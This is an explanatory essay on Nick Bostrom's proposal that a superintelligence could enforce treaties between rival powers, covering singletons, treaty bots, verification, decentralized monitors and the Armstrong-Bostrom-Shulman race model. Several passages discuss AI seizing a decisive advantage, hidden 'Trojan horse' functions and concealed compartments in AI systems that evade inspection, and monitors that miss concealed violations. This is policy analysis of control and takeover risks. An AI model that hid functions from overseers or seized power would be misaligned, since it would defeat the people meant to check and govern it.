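# Nick Bostrom on superintelligence as an enforcer of agreements between rival powers

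## Why would rival powers need an enforcer, and what is a "singleton"?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and writes mostly about the long-term risks of new technologies. Since the early 2000s he has argued that some dangers, including arms races, may be avoidable only if the world gains a way to make rival powers keep their agreements. He has also suggested that a very advanced artificial intelligence could enforce those agreements. Discussions of the idea often fail to separate three claims: that the world needs such enforcement, that AI could supply it, and that having it would be good on balance. The claims rest on different arguments, and someone can accept one without accepting the other two.

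### Two states and a disarmament treaty

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers two nuclear rivals. Each might be better off if both gave up their bombs, and they might even agree to this in principle, but the deal can still fail because each fears that the other will cheat. Inspectors would ease the fear, but they have to be paid and may take home commercial or military secrets. Even with inspections, each side may still suspect the other of hiding a weapons programme.

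A small example with numbers makes the difficulty easier to see. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are not Bostrom's. Higher scores are better:

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A cheats | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by cheating. So A gains one point by cheating, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Bostrom uses the broader term "coordination problem" for any situation in which parties acting on their own incentives produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together.

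Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and that a cheat who is caught loses *p* points. Cheating on an honest partner then yields 4 − *d* × *p* on average, compared with 3 for complying. Cheating on another cheat yields 1 − *d* × *p*, compared with 0. Complying is therefore each side's best choice, whatever the other does, once *d* × *p* exceeds 1. With a penalty of 4, cheating is still the better choice if *d* is 0.2, because the expected penalty is only 0.8, but complying is better if *d* is 0.5, because the expected penalty rises to 2. The treaty is then binding, in the sense that each party has reason to keep it because the expected penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain.

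Monitoring raises *d*, while *p* depends on somebody being able and willing to punish. Because the two multiply, a high value of one cannot always make up for a low value of the other. If the penalty is only half a point, cheating is still worthwhile even when detection is certain. Weak enforcement can also be worse than none. When *d* is 0.2, both states keep cheating and average 0.2 points each after penalties, compared with 1 point each if there were no inspectors.

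Cold War strategists knew the distinction well. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined the likelihood that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it also expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. The possible consequences he considered ranged from the reaction of world opinion and the injured country's political response to military measures, some of which would only restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty, while others would go further. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, he put the question as "after detection—what?" Nearly four decades later, Roberts, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called it the fundamental question about compliance with arms control.

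Restoration is a rather weak penalty. In the example, an injured state that catches the cheat and rearms brings both sides back to 1 each, which lowers the cheat's score by 3 points. That is enough to deter cheating against an honest partner if the chance of detection is better than one in three. But a state that expects its rival to cheat also expects to end up with 1 anyway, so the threat of restoration doesn't remove its reason to cheat. Mutual fear can therefore prevent a treaty from holding even when both states would have honoured it had each been sure of the other.

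Restoration also assumes that the injured state can still respond. Bostrom grants that the ability to detect violations is sometimes enough to support a deal. But he argues that a treaty needs an enforcement mechanism when the threat of the wronged party's withdrawal is not enough, for instance because the violator would gain such an advantage that it would no longer care what the other side did. In that case, withdrawal would not penalize a successful cheater, and better inspection would help only if it uncovered the plan in time for someone to stop it.

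### What AI adds to the problem

Superintelligence could be a prize of that size. Bostrom tentatively defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. The definition leaves open how the intellect works, but the case that matters for enforcement is an AI. The transition is the period in which superintelligence first appears, and much of *Superintelligence* concerns how power might be distributed afterward.

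A single project may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A short head start could be enough. Bostrom imagines a project that takes nine months to go from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which the AI largely drives its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If the project starts six months ahead of its nearest rival, it finishes three months before the rival reaches even the crossover point. Alternatively, the world may be multipolar, with several independent powers that hold advanced AI and none able to overrule the rest. The two-state problem would then recur, with more parties and probably worse weapons.

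Both possibilities involve the control problem, the problem of designing AI systems that do what their designers intend. States that relied on a superintelligence to enforce a treaty would need to know that it would do so and not pursue some other aim.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom calls a world order that could escape such traps a singleton. He introduced the idea in informal remarks in 2002 and wrote them up in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), which a philosophy journal published in 2006. He borrows the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and applies it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. At a minimum, this agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation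 of territory.

The definition doesn't specify who or what the agency must be. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans.

Two further forms stretch the ordinary meaning of "agency" a long way. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom counts the values together with everyone who holds them as the agency. This would remove the dilemma without any need for punishment, because the parties' aims would no longer conflict. But everyone would have to want the same outcomes. Bostrom points out in a note to *Superintelligence* that a selfish man and his exact copy do not share a goal, because each cares about himself. Similarly, two states that both prize "our own security above all" would still be playing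 the game in the table.

The other form is a self-enforcing moral code, such as one that tells its followers to give each other preferential treatment. If enough agents accept the code, and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, outsiders may find it in their own interest to join, and the code could spread until it is universal. Bostrom would call the result a singleton if the code were also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. The penalty *p* would then be the loss of favourable treatment from everyone else, and no central police force would be needed.

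A singleton is therefore a much broader concept than a world government. Shared values or a moral code could create one without any government in the usual sense. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach. A singleton could contain a great variety of agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does.

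In the version closest to an enforcer of agreements, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that does very little and that the people living under it would hardly ever notice. It would act "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as basic security. He warns against assuming that it would have the vices of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand its own powers. *Superintelligence* describes a similar singleton as "more akin to an extra law of nature than to a yelling despot", one that only enforces certain treaty rules.

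Even a singleton that does little beyond enforcing agreements must, by definition, be able to control taxation and territory, which makes the appealing idea of a limited enforcer less reassuring. Its restraint depends on its own goals and internal rules. No outside body could keep it to that limited role, since a body strong enough to do so would threaten its supremacy, and a singleton can by definition prevent such threats. Any checks would have to be part of the singleton, as courts and elections are part of a constitutional state.

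### The problems a singleton would solve

Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He sees advantages in them but also serious disadvantages, and the main one is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. The case in favour rests on four coordination problems that, he writes, may be unsolvable in a world with many independent agencies at the top level.

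Arms races, which head the list, are costly even when no war follows, and future weapons could make them deadly to the species. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already described this danger in terms that match the payoff table. He reported an argument that molecular nanotechnology, meaning manufacturing at the scale of molecules, would be more unstable than nuclear weapons in two respects. Each competitor would have a dominant incentive to escalate, meaning one that holds whatever the rival does, and a dominant incentive to strike first in a crisis. Predicting an arms race does not guarantee avoiding it. People predicted the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it still happened.

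The same pattern appears on a much larger scale in a race to colonize space. Bostrom relies on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which selection favours colonizers that spend all their resources on sending out more probes. Those that put resources to some better use fall behind, and the competition burns up what Hanson calls the cosmic commons.

Evolution could go wrong for a related reason. Competition rewards whatever spreads, which may not be what anyone values. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom explores scenarios in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms of organization but gradually eliminates every form of being that people care about. In some circumstances, he argues, nothing could prevent this except a policy, shared by the whole world, of altering the fitness function, roughly the rule that determines which traits lead to reproductive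 success. A group that adopted such a policy alone would presumably lose ground to groups that had not. Bostrom thought in 2002 that this kind of evolutionary process, or a colonization race, might be impossible to halt once it had begun, so the only feasible protection might be to prevent it from starting.

The remaining problem, extreme inequality, fits the pattern least well. One state, elite group or individual might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. The winner would not regret this outcome, so it is not obviously a coordination problem in the sense above. It becomes one if we consider it beforehand, when nobody knows who will win. At that stage, as Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence*, parties that would be satisfied with limited resources should prefer a guaranteed share to a winner-takes-all struggle that might leave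 them with nothing. The 2005 note acknowledges that the winner might also go on to form a singleton. Bostrom recommends guarding against such an outcome by creating a singleton in advance, which could share the benefits more equally.

*Superintelligence* defines a singleton by its ability to solve all major global coordination problems, so a singleton could solve the four on this list by definition. The more substantive claim is that nothing less than a singleton could solve them. The 2005 note qualifies this claim with "may" and supports it with some references, but gives no general argument. The two-state example shows only that a treaty needs an expected penalty larger than the gain from cheating. An institution that could impose such a penalty only for nuclear violations would make that treaty binding without being a singleton.

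### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the prediction that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, whether or not that is desirable. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not.

His first piece of evidence is historical. Humans have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international bodies. If this trend continues, it ends in a single world order. Bostrom later observed that the strength of this evidence depends on how the trend is measured. A tribe might have united a hundred people, while the largest states today hold more than a billion. That is an increase of seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and one more would cover everyone alive. But far fewer people were alive when tribes were the largest units,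 so a tribe might have contained a thousandth of the world's population. Bostrom thinks share of world population is the more appropriate measure, and by that measure the increase may be as little as two orders of magnitude.

A technological breakthrough could produce a singleton more quickly, because an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up. In one rough historical test of this, the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not found a singleton. Bostrom lists several things that hold human organizations back, such as the cost of conquest, uncertainty about the outcome, and fear of one's own allies. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power, for example, thirty-five of them could then turn on the other twenty-five. He expects a superintelligent AI acting as a single agent to be much less constrained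 in these ways. That seems right for an AI that takes power for itself, but less clearly right for a government that uses AI as a tool. Its ministers and generals would still have one another to fear, though a large enough technical lead would lower the cost of conquest for them as well.

A singleton could also come about by consent. If the four problems require one and become more obvious over time, support for it may grow, and a catastrophe could speed this up. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came directly out of world wars. He also says that if the costs and risks of creating a singleton outweigh the benefits, enlightened resistance may make one less likely.

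Bostrom lists several technologies that could help a singleton form: better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, communication technologies and artificial intelligence. Cryptography could make it harder to form singletons that depend on strong central control, especially as more of life and the economy moves online. Surveillance and mind control might also make an existing singleton perpetually stable by preventing internal challenges from emerging. This possibility provides much of the support for the claim that a singleton will eventually form, because a world of many powers would have to avoid forming even one stable singleton in every century to come.

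## How could superintelligence make an agreement binding?

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways a world that is multipolar after the transition could still become a singleton. One power could pull ahead in a second technological breakthrough, organizations could grow until one dominates, or the powers could unite by treaty. Only the treaty is an agreement, but the other two affect what its parties would have to fear and what kind of enforcer they could build.

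### Breakthroughs and superorganisms

The second breakthrough might be a new weapon, or a leap from brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, to a synthetic AI that improves itself. Bostrom imagines two projects that complete the first transition a few days apart, a gap too small to give either control. Research might then run thousands or millions of times faster than human research. The leader could finish the next decisive technology in days, hours or even minutes, so a lead of a few days could be enough to give it control. Bostrom adds that the advantage disappears if spying and other leaks speed up as much as research does.

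The leader would also have less reason to fear retaliation. Digital minds can keep backups, so an aggressor that could restore its dead at once would have little fear of losing nine-tenths of its population. The threat of war would therefore be a weaker way to enforce a treaty among digital powers than among human ones.

The argument about organizations comes from Carl Shulman, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that competition among emulations would favour "superorganisms", groups whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Human organizations spend a great deal on supervision and incentives because their members have interests of their own. A group with one shared goal would avoid much of that cost and could grow larger before its size became a handicap. Building one requires only a partial solution to the control problem, since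 the builders must be able to give many agents the same goal but need not be able to choose freely what that goal is.

A state could use the same method for policing. In Shulman's example, the state prepares and verifies one loyal emulation, saves a snapshot of it, and runs billions of copies as soldiers, officials and police. Each copy works only briefly before a fresh one from the snapshot replaces it, so its loyalties have no time to drift. Shulman notes that such a force could ban weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution, but could equally maintain a permanent tyranny. The method would appeal to the parties to a treaty because they could check one mind carefully and then staff a whole agency with exact copies of it.

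### Agreeing on terms

A treaty could bring very large gains. The parties could avoid wars and arms races, settle space at a sensible pace, and develop more advanced AI slowly enough to vet each design. They could also postpone other dangerous technologies and set worldwide rules against the abuse of digital minds. But Bostrom points out that states already forgo large gains of this kind, for example by overfishing and overspending on their armed forces.

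One reason rivals may fail to reach a deal is that they have to divide the gains. In Bostrom's example, a deal would earn two people a dollar to share, but it fails because each insists on sixty cents. Advanced AI might make this problem worse. A machine could rewrite itself so that it will certainly follow some policy, then let others read its code to confirm the change. If its consent is necessary and it moves first, it could bind itself to reject any deal that gives it less than 99% of the gains. The others must then accept 1% or get nothing.

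The same power makes threats more credible. A state that threatens a ruinous war may be bluffing, because the war would ruin it as well, so its rival can reasonably call the bluff. If a machine had visibly removed its own ability to back down, its rivals would know that it was not bluffing. Bostrom's remedy is for agents to bind themselves in advance to refuse blackmail and unfair offers, since a threat that cannot succeed is not worth making. But this also works only for those who commit early enough, and two agents with incompatible commitments could end up in total war. Bostrom hopes that the parties would settle on a norm of fairness that each expects the others to follow, but concedes that the outcome is not obvious.

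Nine years later, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) took much the same position in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They thought AI looked especially helpful for enforcing agreements but less clearly useful for reaching them. AI could correct some mistakes, such as military rivals' tendency to overestimate their own strength, but the deeper conflict over how much each side gets would remain. Credible commitments might help hard bargaining as well as discourage it.

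One technical proposal for softening that conflict is "utility diversification". A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and an AI built around one chooses the actions that it expects to score highest. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, suggests combining several candidate sets of values in one function instead of staking everything on a favourite. If *U*₁ and *U*₂ measure how far an outcome satisfies two sets of values, one version is

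*U* = *U*₁ × (1 + *γ* × *U*₂)

for positive *U*₁, leaving out a very small extra term. *U*₂ runs from 0 to 1, and *γ* sets its weight. With *γ* at 0.1, an AI would sacrifice up to about 9% of *U*₁ to raise *U*₂ from 0 to 1.

Bostrom developed the idea for designers who are unsure which values to give an AI. His example is someone who wants the world full of duck-like things but doesn't know whether that means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Picking one at random gives an even chance of getting nothing of value. An AI that values both might find a structure that does fairly well by both measures. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom mentioned the technique as a possible way to implement compromises between competing AI developers.

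For two powers, *U*₁ could represent one side's aims and *U*₂ the other's. The first power would give up little in the compromise if the second wanted only a modest share of vast resources. But if each wanted supremacy over the other, the compromise would achieve little, because no outcome could satisfy both. The parties would also have to agree on *γ*, and they could quarrel over the weights as the two people in Bostrom's example quarrel over sixty cents.

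### Checking compliance

Better inspection should make more treaties possible, but Bostrom thinks monitoring may not become easier. Digital minds could design a weapon or a new AI while leaving little physical trace, and encryption could hide their work from investigators. To address the old worry that inspectors will steal secrets, Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that could have full access to a computer, report only whether it found a violation, and then erase its memory of everything else. Its code could be public, so that all parties could check how it works.

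Reliable lie detection would also help, since inspectors could ask officials whether they knew of any breach. But Bostrom describes how a leader could evade it by ordering subordinates to cheat and to conceal the cheating even from the leader, then having the memory of the order erased. The leader could then pass the test honestly. States might respond by regularly testing key officials for any intention to subvert present or future treaties, but a leader could prepare for these tests in the same way before they began. Ideally, the tests would start before anyone had a chance to prepare, which is difficult to arrange among powers that already distrust each other.

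Lie detection may work better on humans and emulations than on other AIs. Bostrom notes that an AI could have hidden compartments that are very hard to discover. But an AI built to be transparent might be easier to inspect than any brain, and AIs might accept such a design because others would otherwise refuse to deal with them.

### Could transparency replace the enforcer?

In one mathematical result, transparency is enough for cooperation. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code and then play the prisoner's dilemma once, with no outside enforcement. Earlier researchers had found a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe from exploitation, but two versions that differ by a single character will defect against each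 other.

FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof and defects too, so its opponent cannot exploit it.

The difficult case is FairBot against another FairBot. Each seems to be waiting for the other, and if each tried to simulate the other the process would never end. LaVictoire and colleagues show that both cooperate. Let *A* be the statement "the first program cooperates" and *B* the statement "the second program cooperates". The argument then runs as follows:

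1. The first program cooperates if it finds a proof of *B*, so if *B* is provable, *A* is true.
2. In the same way, if *A* is provable, *B* is true.
3. If "*A* and *B*" is provable, then each statement is provable separately. By the first two steps, both are then true.
4. So arithmetic can prove the sentence "if '*A* and *B*' is provable, then *A* and *B* are true".
5. Löb's theorem says that whenever such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. It can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".

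Both programs find the proof and cooperate. In the two-state example, each state would get 3 points instead of 1, with no inspector or penalty. The programs don't have to be identical or even written in the same programming language. The basic version assumes unlimited computing power, but a program that checks every proof up to some length also works if the limit is high enough.

LaVictoire and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a program that cooperates unconditionally. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Transparency therefore protects a party only if its code also shows that it will respond to cheating, because PrudentBot would cheat a power that openly promised to comply whatever happened.

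Transparency also does not settle who gets what. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* recounts an earlier theorem by Moshe Tennenholtz, which shows that programs that can read each other's code can sustain any feasible division, including many unequal ones, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee for itself.

Applying the result to states is harder still. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept, for a setting in which programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. A government might publish the code of one AI and act on the advice of another, or run a secret weapons programme that the published code doesn't control. Bostrom's 2017 paper refers to the FairBot work while warning that advanced AIs may coordinate by means unavailable to humans, which could produce new kinds of systemic failure. He did not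 cite it as a solution to the treaty problem.

### Punishing breaches

If neither transparency nor the threat of withdrawal is enough, Bostrom proposes an independent agency with enough police or military strength to enforce the treaty against one or more signatories. All the parties would jointly oversee its design, relying on what he calls motivation selection, which means trying to control an AI by shaping its goals. Unlike a human peacekeeping force, whose commanders have nationalities and careers, an AI agency could in principle have no aim except to carry out the treaty.

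Bostrom and Shulman call such systems "treaty bots". Many of the jobs they have in mind would require an AI at least as capable as a human. Some agreements are hard to write as legal contracts because they depend on judgements, such as whether a research programme is "defensive". A treaty bot could make those judgements itself, and exact copying could keep its commitment unchanged for very long periods.

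The enforcement agency would still need an effective sanction. Destruction is less frightening to a mind that has backups, and members of a superorganism may not care about personal punishment at all. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created its members. The agency could instead shut down a forbidden project before it gave the cheat an advantage, which would fit the definition of a binding agreement equally well.

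Either method requires great power. Bostrom concludes that an agency able to enforce treaties on rival states' vital security interests would in effect be a singleton, "a global superintelligent Leviathan". Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign strong enough to keep everyone at peace. Even if the treaty gave the agency authority over weapons alone, the signatories' protection would depend mainly on the agency's goals.

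### Can each side know what the enforcer will do?

The weakest part of the proposal is that each party must be confident, before handing over power, that the agency will treat it fairly, including in a crisis.

The worse betrayal would be, the more confident a state needs to be in the enforcer before it signs. Suppose a state scores 1 without a treaty, 3 under an honest enforcer and 0 under one that is secretly loyal to its rival. On average it gains by signing if the chance of betrayal is below two in three. If betrayal would mean permanent subjection, which the state scores at −20, the chance has to be below about 9%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why rivals might accept a fallible inspector for a fishing treaty and refuse a much more reliable one for a treaty that decides their survival.

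Bostrom and Shulman consider two procedures. In the first, the parties build the treaty bot together and make it understandable to both, but this fails if one side can hide a "Trojan horse" that the other cannot detect. In the second, the less sophisticated side designs the bot and the more sophisticated side inspects it. This reduces the danger of a hidden function, provided that the less sophisticated side can build a capable enough bot. Both procedures fail if the gap in ability is large enough, because the less sophisticated side can then neither build the bot nor check one built by its rival.

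A rival power could ask its own AI to do the checking, but it would need good reason to trust that AI. Bostrom and Shulman observe that even if the experts who built a system could verify it, other people might not believe them. They suggest chains of trust, in which each person relies on some authority that can do the check. Rival governments might each send their own experts, though a government without good ones would benefit little from this arrangement.

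Present technology falls well short of what the scheme needs. The leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. An inspector can have all these numbers and still be unable to work out what the system would do in an unfamiliar crisis. Researchers can test the system's behaviour and interpret some of its internal activity, but the evidence this gives them about its aims is far weaker than the proof that FairBot finds.

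Bostrom replies that the builders would live after the transition and might themselves be superintelligent, which would greatly improve their chances of solving the control problem. This is a fair answer to the objection that humans could not design such an agency, but it is less convincing on trust between rivals, because a superintelligent saboteur would also be better at hiding things. Once the parties had verified one mind, they could use Shulman's method of copying a saved state and not worry about gradual drift. But new weapons and concealment methods would eventually require updates, and the parties would have to check each one.

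### A monitor without a central controller

Some critics would avoid a central enforcer. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose an open, decentralized system for monitoring advanced weapons, especially those made with nanotechnology. They reject ordinary surveillance from above because it tends to lead to abuse. Their network of automated agents would reveal information to humans only if it detected a sign of danger that everyone had agreed on beforehand. They cite Thinthread, an early experiment at the US National Security Agency that encrypted data about individuals and unlocked it only if a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled the programme shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

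The watchers in this network would also watch each other, and the system would take immediate physical action against any that malfunctioned. Anyone could examine the system's design. Peterson and colleagues criticize Bostrom for trying to construct a perfect dictator. They argue that people who knew how to constrain one supreme AI should use that knowledge to set up many AIs with checks and balances.

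The two positions are closer than they seem. Peterson and colleagues say that their system would create "an effective monopoly of force", so it too would be a power that no state could resist, but they want to remove any single point from which someone could redirect it. A singleton doesn't need a central government, so a network that reliably enforced rules on every state might qualify as a singleton.

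Decentralization simplifies verification, because a simple monitoring program is easier to check than a superintelligent mind. Peterson and colleagues point to seL4, a small operating-system kernel that has a formal proof of its security and withstood a staged attack by professional testers. But the proof depends on assumptions, including an accurate model of the hardware, and simple monitors might miss a violation that a superintelligence had concealed. Making the monitors more intelligent would bring back the problem of inspecting their aims. Using many monitors would not be enough to solve it, since Bostrom warns that AIs built from the same template might all share the same flaw.

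*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes a hybrid in which states and a central body both monitor the computing power used for AI. The central body could cut off access to the computers and models under its control, while states would keep their own means of stopping dangerous activity, ranging from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. This would give states some protection against the central body, but it would also leave them able to coerce one another, and they would need to agree on when intervention was justified.

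Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that the greatest difficulty with their plan is the risk of a first strike. Engineers could simulate advanced nanotechnology before they could build it, which might give the world time to design a shared defence and release it everywhere at once. But one side could be ready to deploy before the others and decide to attack. Even if nobody wanted a war, the fear that someone else would strike could be a reason to strike first. Peterson and colleagues write that they "see no simple answer to this challenge". Bostrom's treaty agency faces the same danger, since a power that expects to lose its advantage when the agency starts work has a reason to use that advantage beforehand.

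## Could rivals cooperate before superintelligence exists?

While rival developers and governments are still racing to build a superintelligence, they cannot use one to enforce their agreements. They have only ordinary ways to restrain each other, such as contracts, inspections, shared ownership and threats. Bostrom discusses this period in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Collaboration", and has returned to it several times since.

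### The race dynamic

Suppose several teams are close to building superintelligence and the first to finish will gain a great deal. Safety work slows a team down, so each has a reason to skimp on it to avoid being overtaken. Bostrom calls this a race dynamic. In the worst case, the teams are equally capable, so the one that takes the fewest precautions wins. Each team then keeps cutting precautions to get ahead of the others until none takes any.

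Collaboration would ease that pressure. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, lists the other benefits Bostrom expects: slower progress, less damage from conflict, more sharing of safety ideas and a fairer division of the gains. A fair division may also be easier to agree on than it looks. People value extra wealth less the more they already have, so a modest share of enormous gains might satisfy most of them. This would be less true if wealth could also buy a longer life.

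Teams could pool their work, companies could merge or buy stakes in one another, and states could run a joint project. Bostrom thinks a joint state project would need far tighter security than existing scientific collaborations, perhaps with researchers cut off from the outside world except for one vetted channel. He admits that such security may be almost impossible to achieve. But a broad collaboration wouldn't need a large staff, since many countries could have a say in the project's aims while a few people did the work.

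Bostrom would like collaboration to start early, while nobody knows who would lose by sharing, but governments are least likely to take the subject seriously then. He proposes a norm, the common good principle, under which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could adopt it at little cost by promising to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year with everyone. The principle is not a binding agreement, because there is no penalty for breaking it. One participant in the reading group objected that everyone would support it beforehand, but whoever gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it with enemies.

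Early cooperation might not last through the transition to superintelligence. If the winner of a race would normally form a singleton, a world that had cooperated little beforehand could end up fully coordinated, but on the winner's terms. If rivals managed to share superintelligence instead, there could still be several powers that had to make treaties with one another.

### A model of the race

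In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) put the argument into mathematical form. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI. When *μ* is large, skill and luck therefore matter more than cutting safety.

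A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses *s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*).
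- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* / (1 + *e* × (*n* − 1)).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses *s* = *Δ* / *e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up.

In each case, *s* cannot exceed 1.

The last formula is the easiest to derive. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must reduce its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an average score of about *s* − *Δ*. If it stays behind, its average score is (1 − *e*) × *s*. Overtaking therefore gives a higher score when *s* is greater than *Δ* / *e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most *Δ* / *e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

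Take two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and full enmity. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6, which cuts the risk to 40%. The formulas give the following average risks when *μ* is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
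|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. Surprisingly, so does information about capability. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that knows its rival is close behind has to take chances, and on average the second effect is larger. Knowing everyone's capability can be more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it is safer when enmity is fairly low and capability matters little.

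Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, gives a different view in *Superintelligence 28*. He thinks the model is probably too simple to fit reality well and is mainly useful for testing assumptions. It treats safety purely as a handicap in the race, but Brundage suggests that customers might reward careful companies, and that AI designed to work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. Companies would then invest in safety out of self-interest. He also points out that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will be fairly easy to improve once it reaches a certain level. A secretive international project makes less sense if progress is long and gradual.

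Another participant replied that these helpful incentives don't change where effort should go, because the cases that need attention are those where incentives point the wrong way. This is reasonable advice about priorities, but it doesn't address Brundage's doubt about how common such cases are.

### Why a close race is dangerous

In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom asks what would happen if AI developers published their source code and scientific ideas as they worked. Rivals would then differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the front (a higher *n* in the model) and the leader's margin would be smaller (a lower *Δ*).

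A developer with only a small lead could find it impossible to pause for safety work. Some of that work may depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody can do it in advance. Bostrom imagines that it takes six months after the AI is otherwise ready. A team less than six months ahead would lose its lead by doing the work, perhaps to a less careful developer. With enough competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

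A close race also makes it harder to choose a safer but weaker AI. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a team that chooses it may lose the race. A large coalition with a long lead could use the slower version, at least until researchers found a way to make safe AI faster. Even if safe AI always remained slower, the leader could use its extra time to secure enough global coordination to stop others from launching the faster kind, perhaps by forming a singleton. Cooperation before the transition would then partly mean protecting one project's lead, and its rivals may not see that as cooperation.

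Bostrom thinks openness would make a singleton less likely, which he says "might be catastrophic". He also thinks openness would make a small group less likely to capture the future, which he counts as an advantage. Many people could share control of a singleton, so someone can oppose rule by a small group and still want a singleton.

Bostrom worries about a world without an enforcer partly because some future weapon may be cheap to use and very hard to defend against, a danger he later treated as a civilizational vulnerability. He also worries about digital minds. Competing owners would have an incentive to keep copying digital workers until another copy, working as hard as possible, could earn only enough to cover the cost of running it. A country that passed laws to protect these workers could lose the business to places with weaker rules, since software is easy to move.

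Bostrom doubts that several competing AIs would protect humanity by keeping one another in check, as some people hope. Competition among individual *Homo sapiens* did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. A balance of power might also collapse if one AI, or an alliance of them, made a breakthrough. Bostrom considers a more hopeful picture in which AIs compete for human customers as companies do, but companies operate under a state that enforces the law. Without such a state, he suggests, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with whichever great power seemed likely to win.

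In the 2017 paper, Bostrom recommends measures that give developers a stake in one another's success, including cross-holdings of stock, joint research ventures, pledges to collaborate and public support for the common good principle. Developers that expect to share the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. In a note, he adds that a trusted neutral third party could monitor progress at different organizations, help them coordinate at key moments and perhaps settle disputes.

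This monitor would do part of an enforcer's job without the power to punish. But information about capabilities can make a race worse even if it doesn't help anyone build AI, as the race model suggests and Bostrom acknowledges in another note. A monitor that published everyone's position might therefore do harm. It might do better to keep the details private and alert the parties only when they reached a point at which they had earlier agreed to slow down.

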